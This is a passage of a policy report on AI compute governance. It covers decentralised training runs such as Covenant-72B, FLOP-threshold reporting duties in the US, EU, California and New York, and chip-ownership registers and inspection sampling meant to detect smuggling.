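| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Internet, open to anyone | 67.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Data centre | 65.5% |
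| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Data centre | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing, although Lidin and colleagues describe its training as ongoing and tested a version from the first run. Covenant-72B matched LLaMA-2-70B after training on little more than half as many tokens. A short final phase of training on a curated mix of data raised its score from 62.5% to 67.1%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against LLaMA-2-70B's 84.3%. Its developers acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. The results still suggest that a model of this size can be trained over the internet without a severe loss of quality. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B performs far below the best models of 2026.

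### No building to find

These runs worry people who work on compute governance because they don't take place in one large building that could be found. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, so the 20 servers of a full round needed about 0.3 megawatts in total, spread over an unknown number of places. That is far too little for Epoch AI's satellite searches to find. A cloud company that rented out one of the servers would have seen an ordinary customer with eight chips, too few to draw attention even under the customer checks some governments have proposed.

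Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two cases that policy debates tend to mix up. They use "distributed training" for a run that one company spreads over several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" for a run on chips contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. They argue that a government trying to stop a fully decentralised run would have nobody to order to shut it down, and that the network would reorganise itself and continue when a machine dropped out.

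Covenant-72B depended on a few identifiable organisations. One company designed the model, chose the data and set the schedule, Cloudflare stored the updates, and one foundation controlled the blockchain. Any of them could probably have stopped or at least badly disrupted the run, and a regulator could have contacted the developers, who were named on their paper. Kryś and colleagues note that no training system was fully decentralised when they wrote, though some startups aim to build one.

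Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the 10^25 at which EU law places extra duties on a model's developer. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set thresholds, and three of those would regulate or ban training runs starting at 10^25 FLOP. The fourth, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have an international authority monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP, and Covenant-72B used almost 50 times that much.

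That draft treaty also has rules for any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. An eight-chip B200 server has 1,440 gigabytes, so the rules would have applied to each participant separately. Later projects may not need such machines. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes an early run on another Bittensor subnet that split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages, so a participant needed only one chip. The company says the run reached about 65% of the speed of a comparable data-centre setup, but nobody else appears to have checked this figure. A rule based on cluster size would miss these participants unless it counted chips linked over the internet as one cluster.

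### How large such runs could get

The main reply to these worries is that frontier training needs far more chips than volunteers can supply. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call the fears overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing for a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government has few companies to watch. It could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies already know who rents large amounts of computing. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods change how developers can use chips but not how many they need, and therefore expect export controls to stay relevant.

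This argument works well for large companies that spread a run over several sites. For runs like Covenant-72B, it holds only while the pooled computing power stays far below the frontier, and researchers disagree about what will keep it there. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training. In a later, more optimistic article, Epoch AI argued that developers can combine several ways of cutting communication, most of which they have used only one or two at a time, and that connection speeds won't limit such runs any time soon.

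Splitting a training run among many participants makes it less efficient. In the experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight wasted about a third of the computing, so a run needed 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If every further eightfold increase in participants multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as a run with one, though this extrapolates far beyond the eight participants in the experiments.

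Epoch AI sees the number of chips as the real limit on decentralised training. It estimates that the largest decentralised runs up to December 2025 used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest frontier runs. The computing used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their faster growth can last that long.

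To estimate how far decentralised training could grow, Epoch AI compares these projects with two other networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak, enough for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's machines represent about $30 billion of investment, which would buy enough AI chips for 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Folding@home's work could be split into small independent pieces, unlike training, and Bitcoin's machines can't train models, so that comparison covers only the amount invested. Bitcoin's miners invested because they expected to be paid, and an AI network would need a currency valuable enough to attract similar investment. Epoch AI concludes from these cases that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, but will probably not reach the frontier this decade.

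Blockchain-coordinated training may be starting from a lower speed than Epoch AI estimated. Epoch AI put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the 6,190 rounds of Covenant-72B would have taken at least 91 days, so the run averaged at most 6 × 10^16 FLOP a second, roughly 5,000 times slower than a frontier data centre. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' peak speed than to the speed they achieved. Covenant-72B was also no larger than the biggest runs in Epoch AI's earlier count, so it does not continue the 20-fold trend.

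After Templar's founder left, a project called Teutonic took over the subnet and announced a trillion-parameter run for May 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Training a conventional model of that size on as many tokens as Covenant-72B would take 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than three years at Covenant-72B's average speed, though a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less compute. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model that came out of the project, has 10 billion parameters.

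Teutonic also records less about training. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*, challengers submit a finished model, validators test it on 10,000 samples, and the best model earns all of the subnet's payments until another one beats it. Validators no longer see the training updates, so even a careful reader of the records could not estimate how much computing a challenger used.

Reinforcement learning could weaken the argument from small scale. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. The attempts can run on separate machines with little communication, so the work is easier to spread out. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines took part in INTELLECT-2, a run by Prime Intellect that used reinforcement learning to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model further. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting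 model seemed worse than the original, though the cause was unclear.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a network that stays a fixed distance behind the frontier could still reach, some years later, abilities that governments worry about today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the field, warns that if decentralised training keeps scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier runs. That depends on continued growth, which Epoch AI doubts.

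For now, an open run is one of the easiest kinds to monitor. A regulator could register as a participant in a future run like Covenant-72B and download the model, the data and every chosen update during training. But the training methods don't depend on the blockchain. A group whose members trusted one another could use them without paying strangers on a blockchain, which would leave no public record. A government would have to look for the group in records of chip sales and rentals, where 160 chips would hardly stand out. The 32,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 run should be easier to notice, but how much easier depends on how many members share them.

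## Reporting training runs to governments above a compute threshold

The simplest way for a government to find out about a training run is to require the developer to report it. Lawmakers usually attach this duty to a compute threshold, a number of FLOP below which developers don't have to report, so that it falls on a few large companies. This method needs no ledger or special hardware. But the government has to rely on the developer's own record, and the developer may not want the government to know about the run.

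### The American attempt

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups (Federal Register, 2023). The first was developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. They had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the finished weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. The second group, owners of large computing clusters, had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

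Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted as large if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second and its machines were in one data centre, connected by network links of over 100 gigabits a second.

The thresholds for models and clusters are poorly matched. At 10^15 FLOP a second each, 100,000 H100s reach the cluster threshold. Running at 40% of its peak, such a cluster would finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days. A cluster of 32,000 H100s could do the same run in 90 days but has only about a third of the computing power needed to reach the cluster threshold, so its owner would have had to report the run but not the chips.

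The department relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to keep the defence industry supplied. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department if it planned to start a run above 10^26 operations, or to acquire a large cluster, within the next six months. The department would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. After filing a report, a company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending confirmations.

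Officials would therefore have learned of a training run up to six months before it started, when outsiders would have had little to observe. The Act forbids publishing such information unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so the public would not have been told. The Act also lets officials inspect a company's books and premises and take sworn testimony, so they could have checked a suspicious figure, but the rule did not provide for routine inspections. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the paperwork would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

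The department never finished the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). So the government collected one round of answers, which remain confidential.

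### Duties in force in late 2026

The main laws that now use a compute threshold are the EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act. The US federal government has a separate, voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and when | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
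| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Estimated FLOP and how they estimated it, within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | European Commission | A list of the models |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | A report on each new model at release, and serious safety incidents within 15 days | The public for the model report, the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | Model reports and, from large companies, safety frameworks |
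| RAISE Act | Large developers of models above 10^26 | Registration from November 2026, and serious safety incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect in January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Safety frameworks |
| Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Access to a model for 30 days before its release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | Nothing by right |

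The EU's reporting requirement comes closest to the American proposal of 2024. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and so carries "systemic risk". Its provider must then test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer has to reserve its chips before a long run starts, so it can work out in advance whether the run will pass the threshold. The Commission therefore expects the developer to estimate the run's compute before pre-training, the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities, and to notify the Commission at that point if the estimate passes the threshold. The notification gives the FLOP to two significant figures.

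A provider may argue that its model does not belong among the most advanced, but it has to supply evidence, and the Commission will not accept that safeguards make the model harmless. The Commission can also put a model on the list itself, because the provider failed to declare it or because the model seems as capable as those above the threshold. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. The text of the Act on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires the Commission to publish the list and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list need not contain any FLOP figures.

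The duty depends on where the provider offers the model. A Californian company has to notify the Commission about a model it sells in France, wherever it did the training. A company that trained a model in France only for its own use might not have to notify the Commission.

SB 53 uses a FLOP threshold, which includes compute used for later fine-tuning, to determine which developers the law covers, but it doesn't require them to state how much compute they used. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used inside the company. Documents published under SB 53 show which models their developers consider covered, and hence that those models took more than 10^26 operations. New York's registration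 step will give the state a list of companies, not training runs.

Order 14409 covers models based on how well they can carry out cyberattacks, not on the compute used to train them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that federal agencies are to design a classified test to decide which models are covered, and warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. Officials who rely on the scheme would also first see a model when the developer had something to test, after most of the training was over.

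### How to count FLOP

The Commission's guidelines allow two methods of estimating training compute. A provider can calculate FLOP from its chips, or from the model's design using the same formula as for Covenant-72B (6 × parameters × tokens).

Either way, the provider's best estimate should be within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have made an acceptable estimate. It has to keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if it finds that it has crossed the threshold. The developer in the earlier example used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrote down 9 × 10^25. Its error was a third of the reported figure, so it would only just have broken the EU's accuracy rule.

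The meaning of "operation" is also open to argument. Training consists largely of steps of the form D = A × B + C. The rule proposed in 2024 followed industry convention and counted each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Biden's order had defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving decimal numbers, so a literal reading would also count storing the result in D, making three. A run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations under the convention would be 1.8 × 10^26 on that reading. If a developer counted each step as one operation, the same run would total only 6 × 10^25 and wouldn't have to be reported.

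The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, which keeps the rule simple. But a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s at 16 bits and only 1,600 at 8 bits, so the threshold covers smaller groups of chips as developers move to lower-precision formats. A regulator could give less weight to lower-precision operations, but it would have to choose the weights and justify them for each new format. The American order also counted integer operations, whereas the EU threshold counts only floating-point operations, which might one day give developers a reason to train with integers.

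The largest disputes are over which computation counts toward a model's total. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate this data, including any text the developer discards. They exempt publicly accessible synthetic data because a provider may be unable to distinguish it from the rest of the internet. The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

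Suppose a developer has a conventional model with a trillion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens using 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer uses it to generate 6 trillion tokens of text, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at about two FLOP per parameter for each token. It then adds the best tenth of that text to its other data and trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the combined 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer published all the generated text, the total would fall to 6 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would no longer apply, though the smaller model would be the same. The larger model needs its own notification if the developer offers it in Europe, but the compute used to train it does not count towards the smaller model's total, even though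 the smaller model's abilities depend heavily on it.

The guidelines treat reused weights differently from distillation. A developer that merges two models, or starts a new one from the weights of an old one, must add the compute that produced those weights to the new model's total. This looks inconsistent, since both methods pass abilities from one model to another, but weights are probably easier to trace. A developer usually knows which weights it started from, while its training data may contain the output of dozens of other models.

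Compute spent after pre-training counts too. The Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of pre-training through every later update by its provider, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold a year later. SB 53 also adds up compute across training stages. The 2024 American proposal was less clear because it applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs and that neither needed reporting.

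Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which compute counts, because most of it may go into the model's attempts at problems. These attempts are arguably synthetic data, so the unsuccessful ones should count too. The guidelines exclude compute used to train the separate models that score the attempts, to run safety tests, and to run failed experiments whose only result was what the staff learned. Two honest developers could classify the same work differently, and an official who saw only the final figure, rounded to two significant digits, couldn't tell. The provider must also describe its method, which is probably more useful than the figure.

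### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Governments care about FLOP because they expect models trained with more of them to be more capable, and more capable models to be more dangerous. But training compute is only a rough guide to capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor, because OpenAI had spent more of its effort on training a smaller model further after pre-training. Epoch AI had to estimate because the laws above don't require developers to publish compute figures.

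Training compute can vary widely between models of similar size. The Commission looked at eight models with roughly one billion parameters to set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which it normally treats a model that generates language as "general-purpose". The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute, 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with one billion used almost nine times as much. In its guidelines, the Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

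Laws that depend on a proxy can fail when technology changes. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a law article that identifies compute thresholds as a possible example, describes a 1992 US statute that required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties on each machine. Congress expected people to copy music onto digital tape and left copies on computer hard drives outside the statute's definition. People then started copying music from their computers to MP3 players, and a court found that the law did not cover those players. A compute threshold could fail similarly if developers learn to build dangerous abilities into models trained with little compute, and the distillation example suggests how that might happen.

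But the same article explains why legislators choose proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, yet it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. The Commission defends its threshold on similar grounds. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily, even before training, when there is no model to test. A government that wants advance notice of a run would struggle to find another measure that works so early.

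*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) draws comparisons with other industries, including chemicals. Under the EU's chemicals law, a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. A tonne of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a tonne of another, but the tonnage is used to determine which companies must submit safety data. Officials then use those data to decide which substances need restrictions. A compute threshold can likewise serve as a first filter for identifying which models officials should examine.

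Using a compute threshold only to choose which models officials examine is a good answer to the complaint that it catches harmless ones, because their developers face only some paperwork and an argument with the regulator. It works less well for models below the threshold, which officials may never examine. On paper, the AI Act addresses both problems. Providers can contest the presumption that a model above 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add capable models below that threshold or change the threshold itself. In practice, though, the Commission has to hear about a smaller model before it can add it, and a developer that has used 6 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify it.

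Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a US federal law on frontier AI, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI. ARI's plan would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI says only the largest runs now reach 10^26 FLOP. It expects more efficient training to weaken the connection between compute and ability, so it would have the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

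The spending condition could exempt developers who pass the compute threshold. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s takes about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, which would satisfy the condition. With 8-bit numbers, the run needs half as many chips and costs about $70 million, so a developer with no other projects would fall outside the law. More developers would be exempt as chips got cheaper. ARI wants the law to apply to a handful of rich companies, so this may be what it intends, but a group that trained one dangerous model cheaply would not have to report it.

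ARI would also require covered developers to send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research and how closely people supervised that work. ARI wants the law to cover models used only inside a company, since a model can acquire dangerous abilities well before anyone sells access to it. That would reach further than the EU's duty, which depends on a model being placed on the market.

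### Developers that do not report

Unreported training runs are as hard to find under these rules as missing entries on a ledger. Under the proposed American rule, the Commerce Department would have required quarterly confirmations only from companies that had already filed. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission act if it "becomes aware" of an undeclared model, which might happen through its panel of scientific experts, a former employee or the model's public performance. All three are more likely to reveal a well-known product than a model its developer keeps private.

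McKernon and colleagues propose national registries of frontier AI models. Developers would register each model before releasing it, giving details including its size, training data, architecture, test results and the compute used during and after training. Twice a year they would confirm or correct the entry. The registry would not set safety standards or grant licences, which should make it easy for developers to comply. Governments could fine developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register. To help enforce registration, companies would have to check that any frontier model they used was registered.

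The check by customers resembles Chrome's refusal of web certificates that nobody has logged, and it avoids some of the difficulty of applying that idea to AI. A bank that buys access to a model has a contract with a named company, so it can look up the model without a cryptographic proof of which weights produced each answer. Governments could enforce the duty against the bank as well as the developer, which would help when the developer is abroad. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential", but customers would need to see at least the names of the registered models. The bank would still have to trust that the developer was selling it the registered model.

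Registration before release would come much later than the six months' advance notice in the American proposal. It would also miss a model that its developer used only internally, because no customer would ever look it up. To find that model, a regulator would need a record that didn't come from the developer, such as a seller's record of who bought the thousands of chips that a 10^26 run needs.

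## Registers of who owns AI chips

A chip register is a list of AI chips with their owners and locations, much like a national car register. A government that had one could see which companies own enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they had reported such a run. A 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk argued that building a register is not technically hard. Fewer than two dozen factories can make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already mark each chip with a number that is fairly hard to remove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a register could be ready in less than a year.

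The United States has no register of who owns AI chips, although its companies design most of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), these records show how many chips a buyer has received, but not how many it still has. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would let the Commerce Department verify the location and ownership of exported chips, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill.

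### From the factory to the scrapyard

One detailed proposal is for an international non-profit called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that NVIDIA sells for AI.) Manufacturers would send OHGOOD the identifier of every new chip, such as the H100, that could contribute significantly to training a high-risk model. Borderline chips should arguably be listed too, because deleting an entry is easier than tracing a chip sold years ago. Even so, a register of data-centre AI chips would cover only about one in 385,000 of all chips made worldwide.

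A serial number on a label is a weak identifier, since anyone can move the label to another chip. OHGOOD would prefer chips that hold a private key, like the one the H100 uses for attestation. The owner could then prove that it has a chip by having the chip sign a message. A component that stores such a key costs less than a dollar, but it would have to be part of the same piece of silicon, or a smuggler could move it to another chip. The chip also has to be installed and running to sign anything, so a reseller could not use this test on chips that are still in their boxes.

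When a company sells a chip, the buyer, and ideally the seller too, would confirm the transfer within about seven days. Without the buyer's confirmation, a smuggler could claim to have sold its chips to a company that never bought them. Each company would go through an identity check when opening an account and have to name the people who ultimately own it. Two signatures offer less protection here than in the IBIS copyright system, because a smuggler who controls both the seller and the buyer can sign for both.

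Chips often change hands several times. Avellar and Grunewald report that NVIDIA's chips reach customers through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, a few large distributors, and many small resellers around the world. Under US law, NVIDIA is not responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless it knew that the reseller meant to divert it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to check its customer before passing the chip on.

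This rule could tempt a company that has lost chips to smugglers, or sold chips to them, to record a sale to a shell company as soon as an inspector asks to see them. If the company has seven days to report a sale, it could date the sale to the previous week. The register's rules could prevent this by holding the seller responsible until the buyer confirms the sale, and by freezing transfers of any chip that inspectors have asked to see.

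Owners would also report chips that were destroyed, lost or stolen, and large numbers would lead to an investigation. The threshold would depend on how often chips fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year, which is only about five chips. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, guessed a failure rate of about 5%. For an owner of 32,000 chips, the two rates imply 144 or 1,600 failures a year. Until regulators know which rate is closer, an owner could report more than a thousand working chips a year as failed and sell them. Requiring owners to hand in failed chips would make this harder.

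Tracking would stop when a chip went to a low-risk owner, such as someone buying a single GPU for video games. The register would keep the retailer's order number in case investigators needed it later, and auditors would check retailers that sold many chips this way. CNAS similarly suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips from inspection, as long as that part of the market stays small. But under this exemption, someone who bought a single eight-chip server could have joined the Covenant-72B run without ever being subject to inspection.

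OHGOOD's information could be open to each government for chips on its own territory, to every government that signed a treaty, to approved researchers, or to everyone. Its proposed default is full publication, which would let outsiders look for suspicious concentrations of chips and let companies look for chips recorded in their names that they had never bought. But thieves could combine the register with ship and aircraft tracking to find valuable shipments, and governments are unlikely to publish the locations of their secure data centres. Publishing entries after a delay, or only as totals, would reduce both problems but make the list harder for outsiders to check.

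### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is planning a partial register. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the centres' operators, locations and electricity use, and the number of GPUs they bring into the country, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The Vanguard USA (2026), citing the national news agency Bernama, reports that Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating.

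Malaysia's government wants to stop the country from becoming a route for smuggling US chips to China. It has controlled the export of high-performance US chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post. Johari said that some companies had nevertheless rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry expects to introduce a bill in 2027 if the government approves it.

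Operators would have to declare only GPUs that are subject to US export controls. That suits a government whose main concern is re-export, but it makes the register less useful for tracking training runs. A developer could build a large cluster from weaker GPUs that US rules do not cover, and none of them would appear in the register.

The plan may also record only how many chips each operator has, without identifying them individually. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers, or whether officials would visit. If an operator declares only that it imported 5,000 GPUs, an inspector who counts 5,000 in the building cannot tell whether they are the same ones. The operator could have sold the original chips and borrowed others for the inspection.

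Another difficulty is that many operators own only the building. Their tenants bring their own servers, an arrangement called colocation, and may rent them out. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres to obtain a licence before providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing, but Johari said that his ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. OHGOOD would have owners report each rental within seven days, which would partly fill this gap if every tenant had an account.

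An accurate register of chip owners can still fail to show who uses the chips. Reuters reported allegations that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, had channelled NVIDIA chips to Chinese users. Megaspeed says it takes its duties under US export law extremely seriously. Johari initially said he could not see what law would justify an investigation if the company bought GPUs for its own data centres. Later in November he said agencies were verifying the matter. If customers in China used the chips remotely, a register would correctly show a Malaysian company as the owner and a Malaysian address as the location.

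### Checking a sample of the chips

A register is only useful if the chips are where it says they are. Checking millions of them would be impractical, but a random sample can detect large losses. If 5% of registered chips are gone, each randomly chosen chip has a 95% chance of being present. The chance that 60 in a row are all present is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so 60 checks will find at least one absence about 95% of the time. CNAS gives the general formula:

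n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Here n is the number of checks, p the required confidence, N the number of absent chips and S the number on the register. If 5% of the chips are absent, inspectors need 59 checks to be 95% confident of detecting at least one absence, whether the register lists 10,000 chips or 10 million. If only 1% are absent, they need 299 checks for the same confidence, and 60 checks would miss every absence more often than not.

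A smuggler might need only 32,000 H100s for a 10^26 run, or 0.2% of a register of 15 million chips. Finding at least one of those chips would take about 1,400 checks. Epoch AI counts allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations are unproven in court. That many chips would be enough for nine such runs and would be about 2% of the world's stock at the time. If they had all been on a worldwide register, 149 checks would probably have found one.

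A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are missing. If three of 60 sampled chips are absent, the best estimate is 5%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. Sampling is therefore more useful for deciding when to investigate than for measuring smuggling.

CNAS proposed inspections that would give 90% confidence of detecting the loss of 10,000 chips out of a million within any six months. That takes 229 checks every six months, or about 460 a year. CNAS put the cost of a full programme at roughly $11 million a year. Most of that would pay for staff in 30 offices, so additional checks would add little to the cost. Owners would post the chosen chip to a US government office so that inspectors would not have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, short enough that the chip must already have been in the country. They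 would start in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate, inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year would add about a ninth to the replacements data centres already make.

Visits to data centres can cover more chips at once. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of any given chip within six months, assuming inspectors visit the largest sites more often. It puts the cost at about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of their price.

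All these figures depend on inspectors being able to tell when a chip is missing. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). According to the indictment, whose claims no court had yet tested, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and shipped many of them to China. The conspirators then allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two of them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

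If replicas fooled inspectors half the time, a 5% loss would look like 2.5%, and inspectors would need 119 checks instead of 59. If replicas always fooled them, no number of checks would be enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works. They also suggest confirming a chip's serial number through attestation, in which the running chip signs a message, which a plastic replica cannot do.

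### Chips that nobody registered

Inspectors cannot detect unregistered chips by sampling the register. If a factory makes a million chips and registers 950,000, inspectors could find every registered chip in place and learn nothing about the other 50,000.

Manufacturers' sales records are the most obvious source of an independent count of chips. The number of chips made should equal the number on the register plus those scrapped and those passed to low-risk owners. A manufacturer would struggle to hide a large shortfall, since at $40,000 a chip, leaving out 50,000 chips would mean keeping $2 billion of sales out of its accounts. Outsiders would need exact sales figures to compare these totals precisely. A government could demand the figures from companies under its control, but the US could not demand them from Huawei in China. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled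 Guarantees* (2025) proposes random inspections of chip factories to check for production of unregistered AI chips, and inspections of data centres to look for unregistered clusters.

Inspectors would need to know which buildings to search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a separate register of data centres, including some that have no AI chips yet but could house them. It might cover any site that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s. This threshold would catch a 32,000-chip cluster even if its owner split it between twenty sites, but it would miss a participant in the Covenant-72B training run, whose server drew about 14 kilowatts.

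Electricity use offers a partial check on how many AI chips a site holds. Tom's Hardware argues that it is "virtually impossible" to work out the number from power use alone, partly because the chips' actual consumption varies. A site drawing 60 MW could be running 32,000 H100s at full power or about 23,000 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. If a third of the electricity went to ordinary servers, 60 MW would power only about 21,000 H100s.

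The objection is weaker when the aim is only to detect large errors in a declaration. If an operator declares 32,000 busy H100s but its meter reads 10 MW, most of the chips are idle or somewhere else. If it declares 5,000 and uses 60 MW, it may have undeclared chips. Malaysia's exemption would weaken the second check, because the operator could say that the extra electricity went to GPUs it does not have to declare. Electricity companies keep their own meter readings, so the government would not have to rely on the operator's consumption figures. Malaysia also plans to charge data centres for capacity they reserve but do not use, which should make their reservations a better guide to their plans.

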